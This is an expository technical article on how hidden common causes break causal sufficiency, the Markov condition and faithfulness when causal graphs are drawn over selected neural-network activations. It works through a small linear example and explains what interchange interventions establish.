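# Identifying causal structure inside neural networks when hidden common causes violate causal sufficiency

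## Networks as causal models, and how hidden common causes arise in them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Their explanations are often small diagrams of a few internal quantities, with arrows showing which ones the network computes from which. They test a diagram by overwriting one of the quantities and observing what changes downstream. Both the diagrams and the test come from causal modelling, which statisticians and philosophers developed to study things like diseases and economies, where much of what matters goes unmeasured. An old difficulty in that field is the hidden common cause, a quantity missing from the diagram that influences two of the quantities in it and so makes them vary together, whether or not either affects the other. The same difficulty arises in neural networks, which is a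 little surprising because researchers can measure everything inside a network.

### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses causal models whose functions are deterministic. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second under at least one fixed setting of all the other variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Because one such setting is enough for an arrow, changing a parent may have no effect on its child on the inputs a researcher tries.

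A neural network fits this definition almost directly. Each unit holds one number, its activation, which a fixed formula computes from the activations of earlier units. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in a heading of *The Hydra Effect*, their study of a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind, that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input supplies the roots, the variables with no arrows into them, and determines everything else. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small chain network in which the input determines a first layer H₁, H₁ determines H₂, and H₂ determines the output. Any randomness comes from which input is drawn.

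Transformer language models have a more tangled graph. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and of a small feedforward network (an MLP) to the stream. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Only these heads carry information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. In McGrath and colleagues' notation, the fifth layer computes z₅ = z₄ + a₅ + m₅, where z is the stream, and the attention output a₅ and the MLP output m₅ are both functions of z₄.

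An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. This removes the arrows into that variable but keeps the arrows out of it, so everything downstream is computed from the constant. In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite the output of one attention head, for example, and let the rest of the computation run. The new values may be zeros or the values that the same head takes on another prompt. Using values from another prompt is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

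### Common causes and causal sufficiency

Researchers need interventions because they cannot determine what affects what from association alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model whose activations at some layer accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, but earlier layers may just as well encode another concept that affects both. Statisticians call an association produced by a common cause confounding. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives three possible explanations for dependence between two variables: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or an unobserved variable causes both, possibly through other unobserved variables. In a network, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the order of the layers rules out one causal direction but not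 a hidden common cause.

A set of variables is causally sufficient if it contains every common cause of any two of its members. *Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data* (2024) credits this assumption to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, and treats it as a prerequisite for most algorithms that infer a graph from data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that when an unmeasured variable influences two measured ones, such an algorithm accounts for their dependence by joining them with an edge that corresponds to no causal link. The causal Markov assumption, which links graphs to probabilities, is roughly that a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*,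 states it only for sets without hidden common causes.

A missing variable breaks causal sufficiency when it has separate routes to two variables in the graph. Three other kinds of omission are harmless. If the missing variable is an intermediate step between a cause and its effect, an arrow straight from the cause to the effect can account for the same data, as *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) points out. A missing cause with a single child only makes that child look noisy. A missing variable may also reach one modelled variable only through another, as when a researcher drops the input from the chain above and keeps H₁, H₂ and the output.

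Interpretability researchers also use "sufficient" in a different sense. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test this, researchers take the component's activation from a prompt that contains the relevant information, patch it into a run on a prompt that lacks that information, and check whether the behaviour appears. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) uses "causal sufficiency" for a related idea, that one event is enough to bring about another.

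A toy network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the difference between the two senses of sufficiency. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is still correct when B is silenced, so A suffices for the behaviour, and by the same test so does B. But a graph of only A, B and the output is not causally sufficient, because it omits the input, which drives both nodes. Adding the input makes the graph causally sufficient without changing whether A suffices for the behaviour. Causal sufficiency, the property discussed below, belongs to a set of variables rather than to a single component.

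### Why anything is hidden at all

A neural network seems to have no hidden common causes, since researchers can measure everything inside it. McGrath and colleagues observe that this is almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because the researcher knows the causal model down to the individual parameter, can read every variable at once, and can intervene quickly and as often as needed. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies for much the same reasons. An epidemiologist may be unable to measure a trait suspected of causing both a habit and a disease, whereas an interpretability researcher can always go back and measure a suspected common cause in the network.

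But a graph of the whole network explains little. Individual parameters have no obvious meaning, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. Researchers therefore choose a few heads or features to model, where a feature is a direction or subspace of activation space treated as one variable. This choice sets what *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls a method's granularity, the resolution at which it can find a mechanism. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse to capture everything of interest.

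Whether causal sufficiency holds depends on which variables the researcher chose to include in the causal model. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) accordingly defines a set of variables as causally sufficient relative to a given causal model. In epidemiology, a hidden variable is one that was not measured, but in a neural network it is one the researcher left out, often on purpose, and its values may be saved on disk.

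### Where hidden common causes come from

The most obvious hidden common causes are the inputs. Every activation in a network is computed from the same prompt, so two heads that respond to the same word have that word as a common cause, and a graph of the heads alone omits it. The inputs, which are the roots of the causal model, may also be correlated with each other. If someone assembles a set of prompts in which French names always come with French cities, a head that responds to names and a head that responds to cities will vary together even if they share no input token. The common cause is then how the prompts were written, which lies outside the network. A causal model can still represent the resulting correlation, because it allows any joint distribution over its roots.

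Omitted units and directions are harder to keep track of, and in transformers the residual stream makes them nearly unavoidable. Suppose a graph contains only the outputs of attention layers 5 and 9, a₅ and a₉. a₅ is a function of z₄, and a₉ is a function of z₈, which is z₄ plus everything that layers 5 to 8 added. So z₄ influences a₉ by a route that bypasses a₅, which makes it a hidden common cause of the two. The same holds for almost any two components at different depths. McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair has the same structure, although they do not describe their equations in these terms. An input u feeds x and also feeds y directly. In normal operation y always equals x, but setting x to zero does not change y, because the direct route from u makes up the difference.

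In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate graphs over a model's components by sparse linear regression. They acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately in these graphs, for two reasons. First, the residual stream carries the contributions of earlier layers forward in parallel with the components they model. Second, they use a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It never does this perfectly, and the graph does not capture the variation that the features miss.

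Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name two assumptions that interpretability papers tend to leave unstated. The first is that a circuit (the subset of components said to carry out a behaviour) accounts for all the causal pathways, and the second is that a feature dictionary captures all the causally relevant features. A hidden common cause would lie in a missing pathway or feature, though neither assumption is the same as causal sufficiency. In their audit of ten hand-picked papers, six discussed such assumptions in part and none had a section devoted to them. They also found no such section in a second audit of thirty papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the main texts.

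A common cause can also be hidden even though it has a node in the graph, if the researcher records it too coarsely. Yin and colleagues ran 8,551 sentences through the language model GPT-2 small and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens in each sentence. A feature that fires strongly on one word can then have the same recorded value as a feature that fires weakly on ten. If two later features both depend on where in the sentence an earlier feature fired, that position is a common cause that the average doesn't record.

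### A running example

A network with three inputs is enough to show all of this with exact numbers. The inputs u, a and b are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The network has two layers:

- Layer 1: X = u + a, K = u, B = b
- Layer 2: Y = βX + γK + B

X affects Y with strength β, and the route through K has strength γ. The units K and B only copy an input forward, much as a residual stream does. The researcher models only X and Y and wants to know whether to draw an arrow between them.

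Let β = 0 and γ = 1. Then Y = u + b. Both X and Y have variance 2, and the shared term u gives them a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. But neither affects the other, so overwriting X with any number leaves Y unchanged.

Of the five variables missing from the researcher's graph, only u is a common cause of X and Y. Each of a, b and B influences only one modelled variable and looks like noise. K is the copy that carries u to Y, and it has no influence on X. If the researcher adds u to the graph, they can leave K out and draw an arrow directly from u to Y instead. If they add K but leave out u, the hidden common cause links X and K instead of X and Y.

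A deterministic network looks random in the two-variable graph. X is pure noise, u + a, and Y is βX plus its own noise term, γu + b. The two noise terms have covariance γ. Causal sufficiency would require them to be independent, which happens only when γ = 0.

Recordings of X and Y alone cannot determine X's effect on Y, however many there are. Suppose a second network has no route through K, and Y = 0.5X + √1.5 × B. X and Y again each have variance 2, and their covariance is again 1. Because all the variables are normally distributed, X and Y have the same joint distribution as before. But in the second network, raising X by one raises Y by a half.

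Regression has the same problem. A regression of Y on X alone has slope β + γ/2, which is 0.5 in the first network, although the true effect is zero. Yin and colleagues defend their graphs partly on the ground that sparse regression filters out weak dependencies, whatever their source. That defence is reasonable for weak hidden causes, but a filter that let through genuine effects of size 0.5 would let this one through too. Including K in the regression reduces the slope on X to zero. On 16 small benchmark transformers with known circuits, Yin and colleagues' linear method added 0.44 false edges per network on average and missed 1.90 true ones, and all the false edges came from two of the networks. This is mildly reassuring about how often the problem arises in practice, though the networks have only two to eight true edges each, and the counts do not show whether a hidden common cause was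 behind any of the errors.

Now suppose the researcher adds u to the graph but records only whether it is positive or negative. Among inputs where u is positive, u still varies, with variance 1 − 2/π (about 0.36), and it still moves X and Y together. Their correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, whereas it would fall to zero if u were recorded exactly.

The example raises several questions. In a network whose inputs determine everything, do the usual rules for reading independence off a graph fail for X and Y, and can including K in the graph repair them? Overwriting X reveals β, but can any experiment on X and Y reveal γ, or even show that K exists? In a real network, X may also be a direction in activation space that overlaps with K, so that setting one moves the other. And if a graph over X and Y passes every test the researcher runs, how many other graphs would also pass?

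## Whether the causal Markov condition holds inside a network

A causal graph implies nothing about recorded data without a principle that links its arrows to probabilities. The usual principle is the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. In the running example with β = 0 and γ = 1, the correct graph of X and Y alone has no arrow. The condition then implies that X and Y are independent, but their correlation is 0.5.

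This case is not a counterexample to the condition as Spirtes and colleagues word it, because they assume it only for causally sufficient sets of variables. In a set that lacks causal sufficiency, two variables can be dependent even though the graph has no arrow to explain the dependence and no parent to condition on. Their definition of causal sufficiency does allow a set to omit a common cause that never varies in the population. A researcher can therefore leave the prompt template out of the graph if every prompt uses the same one, but not if the prompts are pooled from two templates.

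### Why the condition holds in a deterministic model

The causal Markov condition provably holds for a deterministic model if the graph has no cycles and its roots are independent of each other. To prove this, let W be any variable in the graph.

- If W has parents, its value is a function of theirs. Given their values W is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything.
- If W is a root, it has no parents to condition on, so it must be independent of every variable that is not its effect. Each of those variables is a function of the other roots alone, and the other roots are independent of W.

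The result still holds if the researcher leaves out causes that each affect only one modelled variable. W can be written as a function of its parents and a noise term N, which collects the omitted influences on W. If the noise terms of different variables are independent, then N is independent of W's parents and other non-effects together, because they depend only on the other noise terms. Given its parents, W varies only with N, so it is independent of its non-effects. Spirtes and colleagues call such systems pseudo-indeterministic, because they look random only to someone who cannot see all the causes. The proof fails for X and Y because both their noise terms contain u.

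The causal Markov condition states independences for one variable at a time, and a graphical test called d-separation identifies all the others that follow from it. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction, and a collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

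Conditioning on a collider can make independent variables dependent. In the running example, u and a are independent and both feed X, so X is a collider. Among inputs where X = 0, a is exactly −u, so the two are dependent. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026) credit Verma and Pearl with proving that d-separated variables are independent in every distribution the graph can generate.

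### The whole input, separate tokens, or a few units

The causal Markov condition holds almost trivially in a graph that contains every unit of a network and treats the entire input as one root. No independence between roots is required, and every other variable is constant given its parents. The condition therefore holds whatever prompts the researcher uses, and the researcher learns nothing about the network from it.

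*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a network that decides whether an integer below one million is divisible by 6. The causal model consists of the network's 96 hidden units, in three layers of 32, and the integer determines all 96 activations. The causal Markov condition holds if the graph includes the integer as a node. Without that node, the 32 units of the first layer become roots and the condition requires them to be independent, which is hardly possible when all 32 are functions of the same integer. The other 64 units still satisfy the condition because the graph still contains all their parents.

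A researcher may instead want to split the input into several roots. This would work for integers drawn uniformly, since their six decimal digits are independent. It fails for the tokens of natural text, where "San" makes "Francisco" far more likely to follow. The network's own graph has no arrows between input tokens, but this does not make the tokens independent in the data. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) cites an argument that Shapley explanations, which divide the credit for an output among the input features, should treat those features as independent because a simple feedforward network has no causal connections among its input neurons. That assumption is reasonable when someone sets each feature separately, but not for activations recorded on text that people wrote.

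Spirtes and colleagues take dependence between a graph's roots as a sign that the graph is incomplete, because either some roots cause others or the graph omits a common cause. Both are true of text, since earlier words influence later ones and a writer's topic influences every word. Adding a single node for the process that produced the text, with an arrow into every token, restores the causal Markov condition, but nobody can measure that node.

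Pooling different kinds of text has the same effect. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an example that Udny Yule published in 1903. Half of all fathers and half of all sons have some trait, as do a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters, and the trait is not inherited in either line. In the pooled records, 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30% of all children. Sex is the missing common cause. Similarly, two features of a language model could be independent within a set of legal prompts and within a set of cooking prompts, but correlated when the sets are combined. The graph then needs a node for which set a prompt came from.

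The remaining case, a graph of only a few chosen units, is the usual one in interpretability. In a graph of X and Y alone, the condition fails if there is no arrow between them. Adding an arrow from X to Y would satisfy it, because a graph that joins its only two variables implies no independence. But with β = 0, X does not affect Y, so the arrow is wrong. A graph can therefore satisfy the Markov condition and still be wrong about which variables affect which.

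Adding K, the unit that copies u forward to Y, does not make the condition hold either. The only true arrow among X, K and Y runs from K to Y, so the condition requires X and K to be independent, but their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. X and Y are independent given K, so a graph with arrows from K to both X and Y would fit the recordings perfectly, with K standing in for u. But the arrow from K to X would be wrong, because overwriting K has no effect on X.

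### Why determinism breaks faithfulness

Algorithms that infer graphs from data also need the converse assumption, faithfulness, which is that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph. Deterministic systems often violate it. Suppose three units X, W and Y all copy u. The only path between X and Y runs through u, so the graph does not imply that they are independent given W. But W always equals u, so given W both X and Y are constants and therefore independent. Boeken and colleagues give a more general version in which W is an exact copy of u but X and Y may be noisy effects of it.

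The same thing happens along a chain. In the running example, u determines K, and Y = K + B. Given u, K is a constant, so K and Y are independent even though Y is computed from K. A transformer has such relations at every layer. Given the residual stream z₄ at all positions, the attention output a₅ is a constant, so it is independent of z₅ even though the network adds it to z₅.

For these cases, Geiger devised D-separation, with a capital D, which is stricter than d-separation because it also blocks a path if the conditioning set fixes the value of any non-collider on it, including the variables at its two ends. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a procedure for checking D-separation that visits the variables in graph order. Whenever a variable is a deterministic function of its parents and is not in the conditioning set, the procedure replaces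 its outgoing arrows with arrows from its parents to its children. It then applies ordinary d-separation. To check K and Y given u, for example, it replaces the arrow from K to Y with one from u to Y. K then connects to Y only through u, and conditioning on u blocks that path.

Geiger's version traces fixed values only downstream, from parents to children, so it misses the case of the three copies of u. Knowing W fixes u, but u is a root in the graph, not a function of W. Spirtes and colleagues extend the test to any variable whose value the conditioning set determines, upstream or downstream. They prove that every independence the wider test finds is real, but they do not know whether it finds all of them.

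Let X and Y copy u as before, but let W = max(0, u), the widely used ReLU activation function. When W is positive, it determines u, so X and Y are constant given W. When W is zero, u can be zero or any negative number, so X and Y still vary together. W therefore screens off the common cause when u is positive but not otherwise, and no rule based only on the graph can represent this difference.

In general, no graph has d-separations that exactly match the independencies in a deterministic system. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show this in *Factored space models* with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy effect of the mean. The list is independent of the effect given the mean, and the mean is independent of the effect given the list, because the list determines the mean. In any graph, those two separations together would separate the effect from both the list and the mean,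 but the effect depends on them. The paper adds that even D-separation does not cover this example. The procedure above seems to find both independencies, but that doesn't produce a graph whose d-separations match the data. The example matters for interpretability because researchers often average activations over tokens and put the average in a graph.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose dropping the graph and writing every variable as a function of independent background factors. Without any conditioning, two variables are structurally independent if they depend on no common factor. In the running example with β = 0, X depends on u and a, and Y depends on u and b, so they share the factor u. The framework treats averages and other derived quantities like any other variable, but it covers only finite sets of values. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application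 that interests them but don't develop it.

Some theorems show that unfaithfulness is rare. Spirtes and colleagues show that in linear models with random noise, the parameter values that produce extra independencies have measure zero, so a random draw would almost never produce them. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to much wider classes of distributions and to graphs with hidden variables. Neither result helps much with a complete network, because its exact functional relations make it one of the rare exceptions. The results are more relevant to a small set of units whose omitted inputs act as noise, although even there the trained weights are not a random draw.

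Faithfulness can also fail because two routes cancel. In the running example, the covariance of X and Y is 2β + γ, which is zero when β = 0.5 and γ = −1. Since the variables are jointly normal, X and Y are then independent. X still affects Y, but the hidden common cause contributes an equal and opposite covariance.

### Causal discovery on recorded activations

The PC algorithm, a standard method from Spirtes and colleagues' book, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. This relies on adjacency faithfulness, the assumption that two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on. When the assumption fails, the algorithm can delete a correct edge. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations,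 cancelling paths and exclusive-or connections among the ways it can fail.

Suppose someone runs PC with a perfect independence test on u, K and Y. u is independent of Y given K, so the algorithm deletes the edge between u and Y. K is also independent of Y given u, so it deletes the edge between K and Y. Y is left with no edges, although its correlation with each of the other two variables is about 0.71. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses a three-variable chain of the same shape to explain why PC is not sound when there are deterministic relations.

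Using a finite set of recorded prompts can make this worse. An activation is a real number and may well be different on every prompt in the dataset. If it is, that single unit identifies the prompt and therefore every other activation, so every pair of other units is strictly independent given that unit. A practical test such as partial correlation does not detect this because it measures only linear relations. The edges that survive therefore depend partly on how crude the test is.

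*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several causal discovery methods adapted for deterministic data, including one that removes the deterministic variables and others that add tests to detect them. All the reviewed methods recover the graph only up to a class of equivalent graphs, and none allows for hidden common causes. A set of chosen activations usually has both deterministic relations and hidden common causes.

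A graph learned from a language model's features can differ greatly from the network's own causal structure, as a recent attempt shows. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and recorded the 64 most active features on 300 examples from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They fitted a sparse linear model without cycles and obtained 226 to 260 directed edges per benchmark.

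All 64 features come from layer 12, and activations in the same layer don't affect each other in a single pass through the network. So none of those edges can be an effect of one feature's underlying activations on another's. The dependence must come from earlier layers and the prompt, or from the autoencoder, which keeps exactly 13 of its 256 features active per example, so a feature can become active only by displacing another.

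Meherab and colleagues report a test they describe as interventional. Zeroing the features with the most outgoing edges changed other features 5.65 times as much, on average, as zeroing random ones. But they computed those changes in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2, so the result shows only that features with many edges matter in the fitted model, which is unsurprising. They acknowledge the restriction to one layer as a limitation and advise treating the graphs as partial evidence. Even "partial evidence" seems too strong a description if the edges are supposed to be causal.

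### Two-headed arrows and what they cost

The standard repair is to let the graph show that something is missing. The latent projection of a full graph keeps only the modelled variables and follows two rules:

- Draw an arrow from one variable to another if the full graph has a directed path from the first to the second that passes only through omitted variables.
- Draw a two-headed arrow between two variables if some omitted variable has a directed path to each of them, again passing only through omitted variables.

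The test for independence, now called m-separation, works as before, with a two-headed arrow counting as an arrowhead at both ends. If the full model satisfies the Markov condition, every independence that m-separation finds in the projection is real. These are the projections for the running example:

| Modelled variables | Strengths | Latent projection | Independence it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
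| X, Y | β = 0, γ = 1 | X ↔ Y | none |
| X, Y | β = 0.5, γ = 0 | X → Y | none |
| X, Y | β and γ both nonzero | X → Y and X ↔ Y | none |
| X, K, Y | β = 0, γ = 1 | X ↔ K → Y | X and Y, given K |
| u, X, Y | β = 0, γ = 1 | X ← u → Y | X and Y, given u |

With K in the graph, the two-headed arrow between X and K accounts for their correlation without falsely implying that either affects the other. The graph also correctly implies that X and Y are independent given K. Adding K therefore helps, provided the graph marks the common cause it still omits.

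Ancestral graphs are a more compact alternative. They allow at most one edge between two variables and never a two-headed arrow between a cause and its effect. When β and γ are both nonzero, the ancestral graph of X and Y has only the arrow from X to Y. The arrow means that X causes Y, directly or indirectly, and that they may or may not also share a hidden cause. Algorithms that allow for hidden common causes, such as FCI, usually search over ancestral graphs because there are only finitely many for a given set of variables, whereas an ordinary graph can include any number of hidden variables.

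Almost all units in a neural network share a cause, so if the graph omits the input, nearly every pair of units gets a two-headed arrow. Ten attention heads would have up to 45 of them. The correct projection of Meherab and colleagues' 64 features has no ordinary arrows and presumably has two-headed arrows between nearly all 2,016 pairs. If every pair has an edge, m-separation implies no independences, so the graph satisfies the Markov condition on any data. The arrows also don't show strength, so a shared input that contributes 1% of the variance of two units gets the same two-headed arrow as one that contributes half.

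The number of two-headed arrows depends on what the researcher leaves out. If the graph of the divisibility network omits only the integer, the two-headed arrows can all be kept within the first layer, which has 496 of the network's 4,560 pairs of units. Later units share causes too, but those causes are in the graph. If the researcher keeps only ten units from the later layers, all 45 pairs will generally get a two-headed arrow. In a transformer, including the full residual stream at one layer would have a similar effect to keeping the first layer of the small network. But that would add thousands of numbers per token, and a small graph is supposed to avoid that complexity.

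### A common cause recorded too coarsely

In the running example, recording only the sign of u weakened the correlation between X and Y without removing it. A coarse record can also leave the correlation unchanged. Let U be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let X and Y both equal the remainder when U is divided by 2. The researcher records C, which is 1 if U is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and draws arrows from C to X and Y.

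When C = 0, U is 0 or 1, so X and Y are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The same is true of X and Y when C = 1. Conditioning on C therefore leaves X and Y perfectly correlated, because C carries one of the two bits in U, and X and Y depend only on the other. If the researcher had recorded the remainder instead, which is also a single bit, it would have screened X and Y off from each other completely. So which values a node merges matters more than how many it keeps. The same question arises with interchange interventions.

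Spirtes and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a cue ball strikes two balls and each may fall into a pocket. Given only that there was a collision, learning that one ball went in makes it more likely that the other did. Salmon regarded this as a different kind of common cause, to which the Markov condition does not apply. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "there was a collision" is too coarse a description, and that the dependence would disappear given the exact momentum of the cue ball.

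*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in climate science, where researchers reduce a map of temperatures to its average or its main direction of variation. The reduced variables need not keep the independencies of the full maps. They can also lose real effects, for instance when one map influences another only through a direction that the summary discards. Interpretability researchers take the same risk when they replace a residual stream with a few features.

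### The dispute over whether the condition is true

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other, meaning that the correlation disappears once we condition on that cause. The causal Markov condition generalises this principle to whole graphs. Philosophers still disagree about whether the condition is true of the world.

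In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that one cannot give up the causal Markov condition without also giving up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Their reasoning is roughly that if X's direct causes are held fixed, any remaining variation in X comes from outside influences on X alone, and so amounts to a small experiment on X. If Y varies along with X, then X must be a cause of Y. The running example shows why the outside influences must act on X alone. With u held fixed, the remaining variation in X comes from a, and Y does not respond to it when β = 0. If u is missing from the graph, the variation in X includes u, which also reaches Y by another route, so the variation is no longer a valid experiment on X.

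Nancy Cartwright rejects both the condition and this defence of it. Her best-known counterexample is a factory whose process succeeds 80% of the time, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the desired chemical. Given that the factory is running, the chemical and the pollutant each appear with probability 0.8. If they were independent, they would appear together 64% of the time, but they appear together 80% of the time. If the process is truly random, no finer description of the cause would remove the correlation.

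Cartwright's *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009), first published in 2002, replies directly to Hausman and Woodward. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, was not persuaded. She objects that their premise is really that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects, and she considers the proof invalid in any case.

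Most of this dispute does not apply to neural networks. Cartwright's factory example requires a cause that acts by irreducible chance, as does the most serious counterexample that Spirtes and colleagues consider, the correlations between pairs of quantum particles. A network's activations are functions of its input, and for such systems the condition provably holds if there is only one root variable or the roots are independent. A language model uses random draws to sample its output, but each draw can be added to the causal model as another independent root.

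The objections that do apply to networks, such as Salmon's and Elliott Sober's, are about missing or coarse variables. In Sober's example, bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice both rise over the years, so they are correlated, although no common cause seems to account for all of the correlation. Spirtes and colleagues treat this as another case of pooling, with time in place of Yule's two sexes. If a researcher pools activations across positions, two features that both tend to grow stronger towards the end of a prompt will be correlated for the same reason. In a transformer, position is part of the input, so the researcher can add it to the graph.

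The dispute also concerns modularity, the assumption that one can intervene on each variable without changing the mechanisms of the others. Cartwright doubts that causal systems generally have this property. Individual units in a network have it by construction, but features that overlap in activation space may not.

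## What an interchange intervention establishes

An interchange intervention tests an arrow directly, by overwriting a unit with its value from a run on a second input. Take the running example with β = 0.5 and γ = 1, so that Y = 0.5X + K + B. To test the effect of X on Y, a researcher takes four steps:

1. **Base run.** They run the network on a base input, such as u = 1, a = 1, b = 0. This gives X = 2, K = 1, B = 0 and Y = 2.
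2. **Source run.** They run it on a source input, such as u = −1, a = 1, b = 3, and save the value X = 0.
3. **Swap.** They run the base input again with X set to 0. K and B keep their base values, so Y = 1.
4. **Comparison.** They check whether a proposed high-level model predicts the same result. A model in which Y rises by half as much as X predicts a fall from 2 to 1, which is correct. A model with no arrow from X to Y predicts no change, which is wrong.

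### Why a clean swap is not confounded

In this example, the regression slope from recordings is β + γ/2 = 1. This is twice the true effect because u also affects Y through K. Someone who relied on this slope would expect Y to fall by 2 in the swap above.

The swap avoids this error for two reasons. First, it cuts the arrow from u to X. The value of X in the swapped run comes from the source input, so if the researcher draws the source independently of the base, X carries no information about the base input's u. A randomised trial works the same way, because a coin flip decides who gets the treatment regardless of the patient's history.

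Second, the researcher can run the same input twice, replacing only X in the second run. Clinical trials have to compare averages because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. Let X′ be the value from the source run. In the base run Y = βX + γu + b, and in the swapped run Y = βX′ + γu + b. The last two terms cancel, so the change in Y is exactly β(X′ − X), and in the running example a single pair of runs is enough to find β. In a nonlinear network, one swap gives the exact effect of one change to X for one input, but the effect may differ for other inputs.

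The second reason still applies when the first does not. Suppose each source input has the same u as its base input, as might happen when two prompts differ by only one word. Then X′ = u + a′, and a regression of Y on X′ across the swapped runs again has slope β + γ/2. But Y still changes by β(X′ − X) from each base run to its swapped run. Comparing each swapped run with its own base run is therefore safer than comparing swapped runs with each other.

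All of this assumes that the swap changes X and affects other variables only through X. That is easy to guarantee for a single unit, but not for a direction in activation space that overlaps with K.

### Alignments and causal abstraction

The variables of a high-level model are usually not single units. "The two prices are equal", for example, might correspond to the joint state of several units. Geiger and colleagues use an alignment to state the correspondence. It has two parts:

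- **Cells.** The alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells. Each high-level variable has one non-empty cell, and one further cell, which may be empty, holds the variables that the high-level model forgets.
- **Maps.** For each high-level variable, a map translates settings of its cell into values of the variable. The map may leave some settings untranslated.

If a whole unit is a hidden common cause, it is in the forgotten cell.

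Together the maps define a function τ, which translates a full state of the network into a full state of the high-level model. They also define a function ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, and Lᵢ for the state of the network after intervention i. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

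τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω can translate. So the researcher must get the same high-level state whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then apply it to H. An intervention that has no high-level counterpart, such as changing one forgotten unit, is outside the definition.

For interchange interventions, the researcher only has to choose the cells and say how the inputs correspond. These choices determine the rest of the alignment, because a cell's setting on an input stands for the value the high-level variable takes on the same input. If two inputs put the cell in the same setting but give the high-level variable different values, the abstraction does not hold.

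A trained network will rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which L and H give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, this is the accuracy with which H predicts the network's output. The measure is also less demanding than the definition because it compares only outputs, whereas a constructive abstraction must get every high-level variable right.

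Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (E₁) and whether the second does (E₂), then answers True if E₁ = E₂.

They also built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Two input units encode each shape, and the first hidden layer has eight units. Four of these depend only on the first pair of shapes and form the cell for E₁, and the other four form the cell for E₂. The two output units form the cell for the answer, and the later hidden units are forgotten.

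Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The correct output for both is False, because exactly one pair matches in each. In the base run, E₁ is True and E₂ is False. Replacing E₁ with its value from the source run makes E₁ and E₂ both False, so the algorithm outputs True. The network also outputs True after the researcher copies the four corresponding activations from the source run. This is good evidence about the inside of the network, because neither input produces that output by itself.

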